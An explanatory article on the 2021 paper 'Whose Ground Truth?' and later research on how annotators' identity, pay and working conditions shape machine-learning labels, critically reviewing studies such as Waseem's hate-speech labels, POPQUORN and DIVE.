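# Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and "Whose Ground Truth?" on annotator identity in machine learning datasets

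## What the 2021 paper argues

*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), by Denton, Díaz and colleagues, is a short survey paper about the people who label data for machine learning. Before a program can learn to flag abusive comments or find faces in photographs, people called annotators have to label thousands of examples. Developers treat these labels as correct and call them the ground truth. Denton and colleagues argue that the labels depend on who the annotators are and the terms they work under, so a single ground truth can hide whose judgement it records.

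*Whose Ground Truth?* uses existing research on paid online labelling to advise people who build datasets. It contains no experiment or new data. It was a lightning talk at the Data-Centric AI workshop of NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its five authors worked at Google Research and at Jigsaw, a Google unit concerned with online abuse and similar threats. They are Remi Denton (the name now on arXiv; the paper itself has Emily), Mark Díaz, Ian Kivlichan, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Rachel Rosen. According to a note on the first page, they contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. Prabhakaran is a senior staff research scientist at Google Research who, according to Tech Policy Press' profile *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, co-leads a team there on technology, AI, society and culture, and who earlier used language technology to study racial disparities in policing,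 workplace incivility and online abuse.

### From ten answers to one label

Developers who need labels often use a crowdsourcing platform, a website that splits work into small paid tasks for many remote workers. The best known is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. The developer, called the requester, posts the task, writes the instructions, fixes the list of possible answers and decides whether to accept the work. Several annotators usually label each item, since any one of them may misread it or click at random. Training normally compares the model's output with one target per item, so the requester merges the answers into a single label. This step is called aggregation and is commonly done by majority vote.

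Suppose three of ten annotators judge a comment offensive and the other seven do not. The released label is "not offensive", the same as for a comment that all ten found harmless. The three may have misread the comment, in which case the majority vote corrected their mistake. But they may have recognised a slur that the other seven had never encountered, in which case the vote discarded the only informed answers. Someone who downloads the merged file cannot tell which happened.

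Developers do have a standard check on quality, inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often two annotators give the same answer, corrected for chance. Ten annotators form 45 pairs. In the example 24 of the pairs agree (21 among the seven, 3 among the three), or 53 per cent. The usual correction is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that guessing at the same overall rates would produce. If every comment in a dataset split its annotators seven to three, half of them one way and half the other, p_e would be 0.5 and κ about 0.07. Most developers would take that score as a sign of bad instructions or careless workers.

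Denton and colleagues base their attack on "one truth" on Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which lists the belief that every example has one correct interpretation as the first of seven myths about annotation. Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement between annotators can show that a sentence is ambiguous, that the labels fit the material badly, or that a worker is doing a poor job. They say the usual remedy, longer guidelines, raises agreement without raising quality, because it pushes annotators into choices they may not believe in. Their example is a 2002 project whose guidelines took more than a year to write. Under those guidelines, a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky has come "here" to escape the chaos of the capital counts as locating her in the capital, though one clear reading puts her somewhere else.

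Aroyo and Welty still need to catch careless workers, so they look for people who regularly disagree with the crowd and agree with no one else either. This is a sensible way to catch spam, but it is riskier when the pool contains only one member of a small community, because that person's answers could look much like a careless worker's.

They also hold that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative", a stronger philosophical claim than the 2021 paper's argument requires. Denton and colleagues adopt the practical point about disagreement but grant that some questions have a correct answer, such as whether a picture contains a human face.

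### Who does the labelling

Denton and colleagues first argue that requesters select workers on quality metrics and rarely on their knowledge or lived experience. They cite Lilly Irani and Six Silberman (2013), who observed that platforms present workers as interchangeable by design. Dataset builders also seldom document annotators' positionality, meaning how a person's social identity shapes their understanding of the world. These practices matter for labeling sentiment or hate speech, though they would matter little for counting faces, because different communities can give different answers to the same question, as Sen and colleagues found in 2015. If some communities are scarce among the workers, the majority label will tend to reflect the answers of the better-represented ones.

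The pools are lopsided, though not all in the same direction. For *Income security in the on-demand economy*, Berg (2016) surveyed 1,167 workers on Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower for the International Labour Organization in late 2015. Men made up 52 per cent of the Americans on Mechanical Turk, 69 per cent of the Indians there and 73 per cent of the CrowdFlower workers. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) found that 76 per cent of workers were men and 74 per cent were aged 18 to 34. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 52 per cent of those who gave their gender were women and 80 per cent of those who gave their race or ethnicity were white. Respondents chose to take part in these surveys, so the exact shares deserve little weight. But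 a dataset's likely skew depends on the platform and the country, so a reader who knows only that crowdworkers labelled it can infer almost nothing about that skew.

Majority voting can discard a minority's view even when the annotator pool reflects the affected population. If three in ten people in that population object to a comment and three in ten annotators do too, the majority label is still "not offensive". Choosing annotators and handling their answers are separate problems, and "Whose Ground Truth?" gives separate advice on each.

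Denton and colleagues then make the stronger claim that lived experience can be a form of expertise. A person close to a problem may bring something comparable to the training a medical professional brings to medical images. Their main example is online harassment. Women face more online sexual harassment than men do, and among people who have suffered online abuse, women are more likely to identify it as abuse. They also cite Waseem's work with feminist and antiracist activists on hate speech, and Patton and colleagues' work on tweets by gang-involved youth in Chicago.

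The claim that some annotators know more than others fits a little awkwardly with the paper's attack on the idea of a single truth. If some annotators know more, at least some disagreements have a right answer that the majority missed, so the differing answers can't all be equally legitimate. Both ideas can hold for different parts of a task. Whether a word is a slur in a certain neighbourhood is a matter of knowledge, and someone who knows the neighbourhood has the better answer. How much the word ought to bother a reader is closer to a matter of values. The question "is this offensive?" mixes the two, and the paper does not separate them.

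"Whose Ground Truth?" also limits its claim in other ways. It says that lived experience does not always follow demographic lines. Waseem's activists are a good example, since people choose to take up activism. It also says that personal judgement is not always welcome. A company that wants labels for training a moderation system may need annotators to apply its written policy rather than their own sense of what is offensive. Denton and colleagues ask developers to make this choice deliberately, based on the dataset's purpose and later uses rather than on what is cheap or easy to scale. They add that even apparently objective work can vary with the annotator's background, citing Aroyo and Welty on medical texts.

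### Pay and power

The second layer concerns the job itself. American minimum-wage law does not cover crowdworkers, because they are independent contractors, and a requester who rejects a piece of work may withhold payment and still keep the data. Denton and colleagues rely on Berg's survey, then six years old, for the size of the problem.

Berg's respondents worked 28.4 hours in a typical week. They spent 6.6 of those hours on unpaid activity such as looking for tasks, taking qualification tests and checking up on requesters, which is 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. Counting paid and unpaid hours, median hourly earnings were $4.65 for Americans on Mechanical Turk, $1.65 for Indians on Mechanical Turk and $0.94 for workers on CrowdFlower. At some point, 94 per cent of respondents had had work rejected or payment refused.

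The 94 per cent figure counts workers who had ever had work rejected. Berg admitted Mechanical Turk workers to the survey only if they had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rating of 95 per cent or better. If each task carried an independent 0.6 per cent chance of rejection, about 95 per cent of workers would have had at least one rejection after 500 tasks, so rejections could be rare or common. Workers also conceded that many of their rejections were fair, although 34 per cent thought only a few were justified and 19 per cent thought none were. Their complaint about procedure has more substance, because rejections often resulted from unclear instructions and workers had no good way to ask the requester what had gone wrong.

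Later surveys suggest that unpaid time persists. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who averaged 7.8 unpaid and 14.8 paid hours a week, or about 32 unpaid minutes per paid hour. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a survey of Kenyan data labellers with only 57 responses, women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month. Two-thirds of the Americans surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent of respondents were paid for such time. The research project Fairwork surveyed more than 750 workers in 100 countries for its 2025 ratings, and 31 per cent had experienced outright non-payment, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour standards*. Comparing this figure with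 Berg's 94 per cent does not show a trend, because Berg's question also covered rejected work.

Hourly pay varies too much between kinds of work for a simple comparison. Raymond and colleagues put the Egyptian average at $1.22. The median in the American survey was $15, but most of those respondents worked for contracting firms rather than picking up tasks on an open platform. Professional credentials may not protect workers from platform terms. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, summarises Posada's argument that gig-style conditions are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

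The legal position has changed a little since 2021. In June 2026 the ILO adopted a convention on platform work, which covers data work (Digital Watch, *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*). It applies to the self-employed as well as to employees (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193*, 2026), so it would cover the contractors whom American wage law leaves out. Governments must still decide whether to ratify it (Ius Laboris, *ILO adopts global standard on platform work*, 2026).

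Denton and colleagues present all this as a problem for the data as well as the workers, but their support for the claim about data is thinner. They can cite crowdworkers who report that poor communication harms their work. In the newer American survey, more than half of the workers with a target time per task said it was often too short for accuracy. One described having five paid minutes to review a video that might run for three hours. It is hard to believe that such labels are good, but these are workers' reports and not measured error rates. Berg also mentions an experiment by Mason and Watts on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay increased the amount of work but not its quality, though workers on online forums dispute this. Given this evidence, it would be unwise to rest the case for fair pay on better labels, and the case doesn't need them.

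The other half of the second layer is power, and here the paper draws on fieldwork by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020). For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, they observed two annotation companies in mid-2019, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers. At both companies, doubts about a label went from annotator to reviewer to team leader and finally to the client, whose decision was final. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, recalled being entirely sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and then concluding that she had been wrong.

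One client asked the Buenos Aires team to classify vehicles entering a petrol station but gave it no categories, so the team could sort them however it liked. The workers found this uncomfortable and considered what the client would want before what the video showed. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, the quality analyst.

Miceli and colleagues studied companies rather than crowdsourcing platforms because they expected the hierarchy to be easier to see there. Denton and colleagues apply the finding to platforms as well, which is plausible but goes beyond what the fieldwork covered. Platform workers have a strong reason to defer, since they can lose payment over a wrong guess. But they have no one like Elisabeth or Nati on site, so they have much less to go on when guessing.

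### When workers guess what the requester wants

The two layers are in tension. If identity and experience shape labels, a more varied pool of workers should yield more varied answers, but it may yield the same answers as before if workers give the answer they think the requester would give instead of their own. Miceli and colleagues offered their study as a corrective to research that looked for bias mainly in annotators' own subjectivity. Denton and colleagues cite it to support their second layer but do not work out how it affects the first.

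One of the projects in Sofia shows how little of an annotator's background may reach the data. The company worked only with refugees and migrants from the Middle East. A client sent photographs and asked for each person's sex, age band and ethnicity, with seven options for ethnicity: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no entry for the Middle East, so the annotators could not label anyone as Middle Eastern. They found the work easy, and their coordinator could not recall any questions about it.

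Selecting workers can have the same effect as deference. CrowdFlower graded its workers partly by their accuracy on test questions with answers fixed in advance. This removes careless workers from factual tasks, but on subjective tasks it would favour workers who think like the person who wrote the test. A former worker for the platform Outlier complained to AWU-CWA and TechEquity about projects that were "subjective but they like to say it is objective".

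Suppose that five of the ten annotators privately found the comment offensive, but two of those five guessed that the requester would not and answered accordingly. The count would be three to seven. Keeping all ten answers separate, which is the remedy for majority voting, would not recover the two missing views because they were never recorded. Some annotators may also defer more than others. People who need the money have the most to lose from a rejection, and 38 per cent of the Americans and 49 per cent of the Indians among Berg's Mechanical Turk respondents depended on crowdwork as their main income. If the people who need the money belong disproportionately to some group, that group's dissent would be lost first.

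Pressure to conform to the requester's view makes it hard to interpret a finding that two groups of annotators label alike. The groups may see the matter alike, or both may be imitating the requester. A difference that appears despite this pressure is better evidence that the groups see the matter differently, although it could also come from one group reading the instructions differently.

### Advice for five stages

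The paper ends with fourteen recommendations, spread over five stages of building a dataset. Twelve of them begin with the word "Consider", so a developer could follow most of them without changing anything. They set no minimum wage and no number of annotators per group. CrowdWorkSheets, the 2022 framework that grew out of the paper, is meant to reduce this looseness. The order of the stages is still useful because early decisions limit which problems can be fixed later.

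The first stage is task formulation. The developer decides whether the task calls for annotators' own judgement, what training or lived experience it needs, and whether the finished dataset will contain individual answers or only merged ones. Clear instructions at this stage also help keep workers from spending time on work that the requester then rejects over a misunderstanding. This is also the best stage to address deference. If the requester says explicitly that the task calls for workers' own opinions, and pays them regardless of what those opinions are, this removes much of the reason to guess what the requester wants.

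Denton and colleagues do not think there is a single correct pool of annotators. They suggest starting with the communities that the model will affect most and those that could be harmed by their absence from the pool. They connect this choice to pay, because where most annotators are women, as a 2018 study found in the United States, low pay mainly affects women.

The choice of platform also determines which workers a requester can reach, what minimum pay applies and whether annotators can send back questions. "Whose Ground Truth?" warns that platforms often ask for a price per item and may set a low default, which hides the hourly rate. Ten cents for an item that takes 90 seconds is $4 an hour, or about $3.10 after adding Berg's 18 unpaid minutes for each paid hour.

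For the analysis stage, "Whose Ground Truth?" recommends keeping disagreement as information, so the comment in the example would keep its three-to-seven split, and looking for systematic differences between sociodemographic groups. For release, it recommends a standard form of documentation, for which several templates already existed in 2021, and aggregate statistics on who the annotators were. Where applicable, it also recommends releasing each annotator's individual labels.

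From those last two items, individual answers and only aggregate demographics, an outside researcher can see that annotator 7 dissented and that, say, 40 per cent of the pool were women, but not whether annotator 7 was one of them. Only the developer, who can link answers to demographics, can compare groups as the paper recommends one stage earlier.

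## Studies that compare groups of annotators

Researchers can test whether background affects labels by giving the same items to two groups and comparing the answers. Denton and colleagues rely on several such comparisons to argue that annotators' social and cultural background matters. The groups in these studies labeled differently, but most differed in profession, activism or local knowledge, so the studies provide less evidence about race, gender or age than a reader of the 2021 paper might assume.

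### Scholars, doctors and community workers

In *Turkers, Scholars, "Arafat" and "Peace"* (2015), Sen, Giesel and colleagues asked 39 Mechanical Turk workers and 72 scholars to rate from 0 to 4 how closely pairs of concepts were related. Developers use ratings like these to train and test programs that estimate relatedness, for example in search engines. Of the 200 pairs, 50 were everyday ones and the rest came from history, biology and psychology. The participants made 7,921 judgements.

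On the everyday pairs, the average ratings of crowdworkers and scholars correlated at 0.91, close to the 0.94 that Sen and colleagues estimated for two samples from the same group. On the specialist pairs, the correlation between crowdworkers and scholars in the relevant field was only 0.76. Crowdworkers gave "sexuality" and "African history" an average rating of 0.60, while historians gave the pair 2.80. One program's estimates for the psychology pairs correlated at 0.67 with crowdworkers' ratings but at only 0.22 with psychologists' ratings, even after the program was trained on the psychologists' answers.

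The specialists were also more consistent. When the same person rated a specialist pair twice, the two ratings differed by an average of 0.26 for experts in the field and 0.54 for crowdworkers. This suggests that much of the gap came from knowledge rather than taste.

Denton and colleagues fairly cite the study to show that communities can interpret a subjective task differently. But the study compared professional communities, and all the scholars had graduate degrees, compared with 13 per cent of the crowdworkers. Sen and colleagues also concluded that crowdworkers do well where the necessary knowledge is widely shared, as in checking a mailing address, though they found exceptions even there. Crowdworkers rated the pair "Arafat" and "peace" at 0.33, while scholars rated it at 2.38, and Sen and colleagues could not explain the difference.

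In the 2021 paper, Denton and colleagues cite Aroyo and Welty to show that even apparently objective medical annotation varies with background. Aroyo and Welty did find such variation, but they were arguing against the belief that experts make better annotators. They asked medical experts and crowdworkers which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence said that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts marked "causes" because they knew it to be true, although the sentence does not say so. The crowdworkers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation.

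Overall accuracy was 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts. The scores were this close largely because of a single relation, "associated with", on which the experts scored 0.31 and the crowd 0.87. Across the other eleven relations, the experts averaged 0.84 and the crowd 0.80. Medical knowledge may therefore have helped with part of the task, but it reduced accuracy where annotators had to report only what the text said. This result fits poorly with the 2021 paper's comparison between lived experience and medical training.

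Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, come closer to what Denton and colleagues mean by lived experience. The study compared two African American Chicagoans, hired through a local violence-prevention organisation, with two social work students, one African American and one White. All four labelled 1,851 tweets containing images, from a network of gang-involved young people, for aggression, loss and substance use.

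The community experts saw aggression in 13.4 and 20.3 per cent of the tweets, and the students in 2.9 and 4.8 per cent. The two groups' rates for loss and substance use were much closer. Interviews help explain the gap in aggression. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" one, which shows disrespect. The two groups disagreed about aggression in 19 per cent of all tweets but in about 42 per cent of those showing a hand gesture. Adding more students would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

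Denton and colleagues say this work "demonstrated" the importance of local expertise, which is a little strong for four annotators. Patton and colleagues also prepared the groups differently. The students practised for two weeks and learned to consider alternative readings, while the experts were deliberately given no definition of aggression. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts erred towards flagging because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, and that the students may have held back to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. The researchers did not check any label against later events, so the study cannot show whose threshold was better. Shared race may not have been enough, since both students, including the African American one, flagged aggression far less often than either expert.

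### Activists and the crowd

Denton and colleagues cite Waseem (2016), *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, for an effect on models. Feminist and antiracist activists labelled 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, and workers on CrowdFlower then labelled the same tweets. The activists found less hate speech than the crowd, so being close to a problem doesn't always make annotators flag more. The activists put about 15 per cent of the tweets in one of the three hateful categories, compared with about 26 per cent by the crowd's majority vote. For racism alone, the figures were 1.4 and 5.8 per cent.

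Some of the difference may come from the procedure. Activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, but crowd workers could not, and they saw only tweets that the activists had labeled. To protect the activists' privacy, Waseem also treated them as a single annotator, so disagreement among them cannot be measured.

Waseem then trained classifiers, programs that assign each tweet to a category, on each set of labels. The usual score for a classifier is F1, which combines precision (the share of tweets it put in a category that belonged there) with recall (the share of tweets belonging in that category that it found). Denton and colleagues summarise the result as "better aligned models".

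| Waseem | Activist labels | Crowd majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in a hateful category | 15.2% | 26.3% |
| Baseline F1 | 77.77 | 70.84 |
| F1 with the selected best features | 91.19 | 83.88 |
| Gain over baseline | 13.42 | 13.04 |

Each classifier was tested on labels from its own group, so the score of 91.19 shows only that a classifier trained on activists' labels was good at predicting other labels by activists. A group that labelled every tweet "neither" would produce a classifier with a perfect score on this kind of test. The score does not show that the activist-trained classifier was better than the crowd-trained one at finding hate speech, because the two were not tested on the same labels.

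The baselines show how much this matters. They match what a program would score by answering "neither" every time. If a fraction p of the tweets really are "neither", and F1 is averaged over the categories in proportion to their size, that program scores

F1 = 2p² / (1 + p).

Waseem reports baseline recalls of 84.76 per cent on the activist labels and 79.80 per cent on the crowd labels, which give F1 scores of 77.8 and 70.8. (The crowd recall is hard to reconcile with Waseem's label counts, in which only 72 per cent of the crowd's labels are "neither".) So the activist baseline was about seven points higher because "neither" was more common in the activist test labels. The trained classifiers added nearly the same number of points to each baseline.

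The activists' labels still do better on one reasonable measure. The classifier trained on them closed 60 per cent of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, while the one trained on the crowd's labels closed 45 per cent. That could mean the activists applied a more consistent standard, which would be useful, but the comparison depends on which features are used. With every feature included, the crowd-trained classifier gained 15.6 points and the activist-trained one 13.0.

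Waseem ran one test on labels from neither group, using an older dataset that Waseem and Dirk Hovy had annotated. On the simple choice between hateful and not hateful, the new system scored 70.05 and the earlier one 69.94. The new system did much worse at separating racism from sexism, scoring 53.43 against 73.89. These results give little support to "better aligned", though the older labels are also problematic because the two researchers produced them themselves.

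A developer who decides that activists' judgement is the right standard has good reason to train on their labels, but Waseem's scores cannot justify that decision about whom the model should agree with. Waseem also found a cheaper way to approximate the activists' labels. Where the crowdworkers all agreed, their labels matched the activists' well (κ = 0.70, against 0.34 for the majority vote), so a developer could use activists only for tweets on which the crowdworkers disagreed. But the tweets with unanimous labels were presumably easier, and crowdworkers who had never met a particular slur could all agree and be wrong.

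### Race, gender and age

None of these studies was designed to compare demographic groups. Prabhakaran and Díaz, who wrote "Whose Ground Truth?" with three others, had published a more direct test with Davani earlier in 2021. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* measured how well each annotator in three existing datasets agreed with the majority label. In an emotion dataset, 27 of the 82 annotators had a κ below 0.3 with the majority on whether a text expressed disgust. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement.

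Annotators with low agreement scores may have held minority views or been careless. Each person in the sentiment dataset supplied only about 40 labels, so some low scores could also be due to chance. Comparing groups helps because there is no obvious reason for carelessness to vary with race or politics. Average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference (p = .03). Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference.

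The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. The significance test is also puzzling, because its degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 scores, although the dataset had only 1,481 annotators. If some people were counted more than once, the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. The study shows that majority voting represents many individuals poorly, but it is less convincing on whether they come disproportionately from one racial group.

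Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected new labels from a much better sample for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people recruited through the research platform Prolific to match the US population by sex, age and race. Participants rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, rated the politeness of emails, rewrote emails to be more polite, or answered reading-comprehension questions.

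On the five-point offensiveness scale, Black participants rated the same comment 0.29 points higher than White participants did, while men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. Black participants also rated emails as more polite, by 0.13 points, so they were not harsher judges in general. In reading comprehension, people with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than those who had finished only high school. This supports the warning in "Whose Ground Truth?" about apparently objective tasks, but the comprehension questions had right answers, so there is no reason to preserve the wrong ones as a perspective.

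The significance levels in POPQUORN should be treated with caution because Pei and Jurgens's statistical model allows for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being harsher than others. Each of the 262 people on the offensiveness task rated about 50 comments, and the model treats those ratings almost as if they came from 50 different people. A few unusually strict raters can therefore produce what looks like a group difference. The age results may be an example. People in their late fifties rated comments no differently from those aged 18 to 25, people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher, and for those over 65 the difference shrank to 0.12.

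Pei and Jurgens also report that White participants' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' original scores, compared with roughly 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. They infer that White annotators probably produced the original scores, but group size could explain much of the gap. Each comment received 8.7 ratings on average, so in a sample that mirrors the US population, perhaps six came from White participants and one from a Black participant. An average of six ratings is far less noisy than a single rating. At this task's level of agreement (0.29), replacing six ratings with one from the same population would by itself lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, and replacing them with two would lower it to about 0.53.

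Prabhakaran and Díaz later worked on *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study that avoids the problem of unequal groups. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age band and ethnicity. After removing careless raters, they had 637. The raters judged 1,000 pairs, each made up of a written prompt and the picture an AI system had generated from it. In the resulting dataset, called DIVE, 20 to 30 people rated each picture on how harmful they personally found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

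A randomly chosen woman gave a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 for a rater in the youngest age band compared with one in the oldest. When raters estimated the harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for race. Raters apparently had some idea of how other people's reactions might differ from their own.

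Rastogi and colleagues divided agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 indicates a shared outlook. Young people as a whole scored 1.04, but combining age with race revealed a higher score of 1.39 for young Black raters. Agreement in DIVE was low overall (0.24), so young Black raters may still have disagreed with each other a lot.

Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews with five raters per picture to see whether such differences would change a decision. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that a panel of raters from outside their group would have passed. That is about 6 per cent, a modest share of one set, but it could amount to a great many pictures on a large service. The set over-represents disputed cases because the researchers favoured pictures that earlier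 reviewers had disagreed on.

This selection affects another of their findings, that the diverse raters caught harms which reviewers trained in safety policy had missed. In 366 of the 1,000 cases, the person who submitted the picture had called it unsafe and all five policy reviewers had called it safe. Including so many of these cases will make the policy reviewers look lenient. Rastogi and colleagues also had no demographic data on those reviewers, so they could not separate the effects of policy training and background. All raters lived in the United States or Britain, and the groups were coarse, with the "East Asian" group including people from the Middle East.

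A higher average score can mean that a group sees more harm, or only that it uses the upper end of the scale more freely. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhakaran and Díaz co-wrote, proposes a way to distinguish the two. It tests whether an item that a group scores 4 is more likely to be a real violation than one it scores 3, and whether the group generally scores violations above harmless items. Two groups could do equally well on both tests even if one gives higher scores throughout.

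Someone still has to decide what counts as a real violation, and Mishra and colleagues use the verdicts of either trained reviewers or the other crowd raters. They suggest using the measure to select raters within each group, which could repeat a problem with CrowdFlower's test questions. A rater who notices a harm missing from those verdicts would look unresponsive and might lose the job.

### Recruiting for experience or asking about it

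All these studies treat background as something a person brings to the task, however the task is designed. In *Activating the Annotator*, an experiment from October 2026, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed tested whether the task can bring relevant experience to mind. They recruited 104 annotators in the United States and Canada, half of whom had direct experience of the topic they would judge: immigration, minority religion, or gender and sexuality. Each annotator rated ten ambiguous posts, from a set of 30, for harm on a five-point scale.

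Before labelling, 60 of the annotators read a short scenario and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own lives. A language model then summarized what they had said in the first person, under instructions to add nothing, and they could consult the summary while they labelled. The other 44 labelled the posts without these steps.

Annotators recruited for relevant experience did not give detectably different harm ratings from the others (p = .61), although they did feel that the posts were more relevant to their own lives. The conversation raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029). The effect was somewhat larger among annotators without the experience that Munir and colleagues had screened for. Some of these annotators drew on a different part of their background, for example using their class or regional upbringing to judge posts about gender.

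For a developer following "Whose Ground Truth?", this would mean that choosing the right people is not enough if the task doesn't prompt them to use what they know. But the null result for recruitment is weak evidence, because a difference of 0.34 points only just reached significance in this experiment. It could easily have missed one the size of POPQUORN's 0.29-point gap between Black and White participants. Munir and colleagues also wrote the posts so that people with relevant experience would plausibly read them differently, so they regard their effects as an upper limit on what the conversation would achieve with ordinary posts.

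The annotators may also have responded to what they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just spent several minutes discussing prejudice with a chatbot can guess that the study is about noticing it. Munir and colleagues reply that the conversation made annotators disagree more, whereas pressure towards one expected answer should have made them agree. This supports their case but isn't conclusive, because answers would also vary more if some annotators acted on their guess and others ignored it. The annotators also consulted a language model's summary of their experience, and the summary itself may have influenced their answers.

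## How well identity predicts a person's labels

Comparisons between groups of annotators show whether the groups differ on average. A developer who treats demographics as a stand-in for perspective also needs an annotator's group to predict how that annotator will label. A large study can find a clear difference between two group averages even when group membership is almost useless for predicting any one person's labels.

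### Two groups and one comment

Suppose two groups of equal size read the same comment, and 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B find it offensive. A majority vote within each group gives opposite labels. Half of all the readers find it offensive, so if "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4 per cent, of the variation. The other 96 per cent is among people in the same group.

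Someone guessing a person's answer without knowing their group would be right half the time. Someone who knew the group would do best to guess "offensive" for everyone in A and "not offensive" for everyone in B, and would be right 60 per cent of the time. Concluding that a particular member of A finds the comment offensive because most of A does would be wrong for 40 per cent of the group. This mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy.

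Knowing a person's group helps in this example only because the majorities in the two groups chose different labels. If the figures were 30 and 20 per cent, the best guess would be "not offensive" for everybody, and it would be right 75 per cent of the time with or without knowing the group. A real difference between groups may therefore not improve guesses about individuals at all.

### Models with one output per annotator

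A classifier trained on majority labels predicts one label per text, so it cannot predict that two annotators will disagree. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried models that predict each annotator's label separately. In one version, a single language model feeds a separate final layer for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. A developer who wants a single label can take the majority of the layers' predictions, and the split among them gives some idea of how contested the text is. On hate speech and emotions, such models generally did as well as or better than models trained on majority labels.

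This design uses no demographic information. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added demographic information in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using toxicity ratings from 5,002 American annotators. They inserted an extra layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, between the shared model and the individual layers. As a control, they also shuffled annotators among the groups at random. For women's labels, the average F1 score was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

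That result is now mostly of historical interest. The language model was small, and the group layers covered only one attribute at a time. Demographics also had little room to improve the predictions, because the model already had a layer for every annotator. The comparison tested whether group information helps predict the labels of annotators the model was trained on, whereas a developer deciding whom to recruit has no labels from those people yet.

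### Demographic profiles as name tags

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each annotator's rating. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, for a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number, or both. They tested the model on annotators whose labels it had seen in training and on annotators who were new to it. Each result is an average over 30 training runs.

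When the texts were new but the annotators were familiar, the attributes improved predictions somewhat and the ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID numbers alone. When the annotators were new, the attributes barely helped.

This is odd at first sight. If the model had learned how older women tend to rate, that should have helped with an older woman it had never encountered. Orlikowski and colleagues found the explanation by separating annotators with common profiles from those with unique ones. The large gains came from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education nobody else in the test set shared. For people with common profiles there was no consistent gain. A profile such as "Hispanic, 40 to 44, a woman, a college degree" was working as a name tag, and the model had learned one annotator's habits. (It also follows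 that publishing full profiles beside individual labels could make some annotators identifiable.)

The groups may still have had shared patterns to learn. Perhaps only 35 of POPQUORN's offensiveness raters were Black, for example, so the model had few people to learn from when separating a group tendency from personal habits. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which adding attributes improved predictions and adding IDs made them worse than using the text alone.

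### Better predictions for groups than for individuals

Demographics can be poor predictors of individuals and still improve predictions about groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (October 2026), using POPQUORN and two datasets that Díaz and Prabhakaran helped create, DICES and D3CODE. They first estimated how much of the disagreement about a given text each demographic attribute explains. The strongest attribute in each dataset explained 6.2 per cent in D3CODE (whose annotators came from 21 countries), 2.6 per cent in POPQUORN and 1.7 per cent in DICES. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was 63 to 71 per cent.

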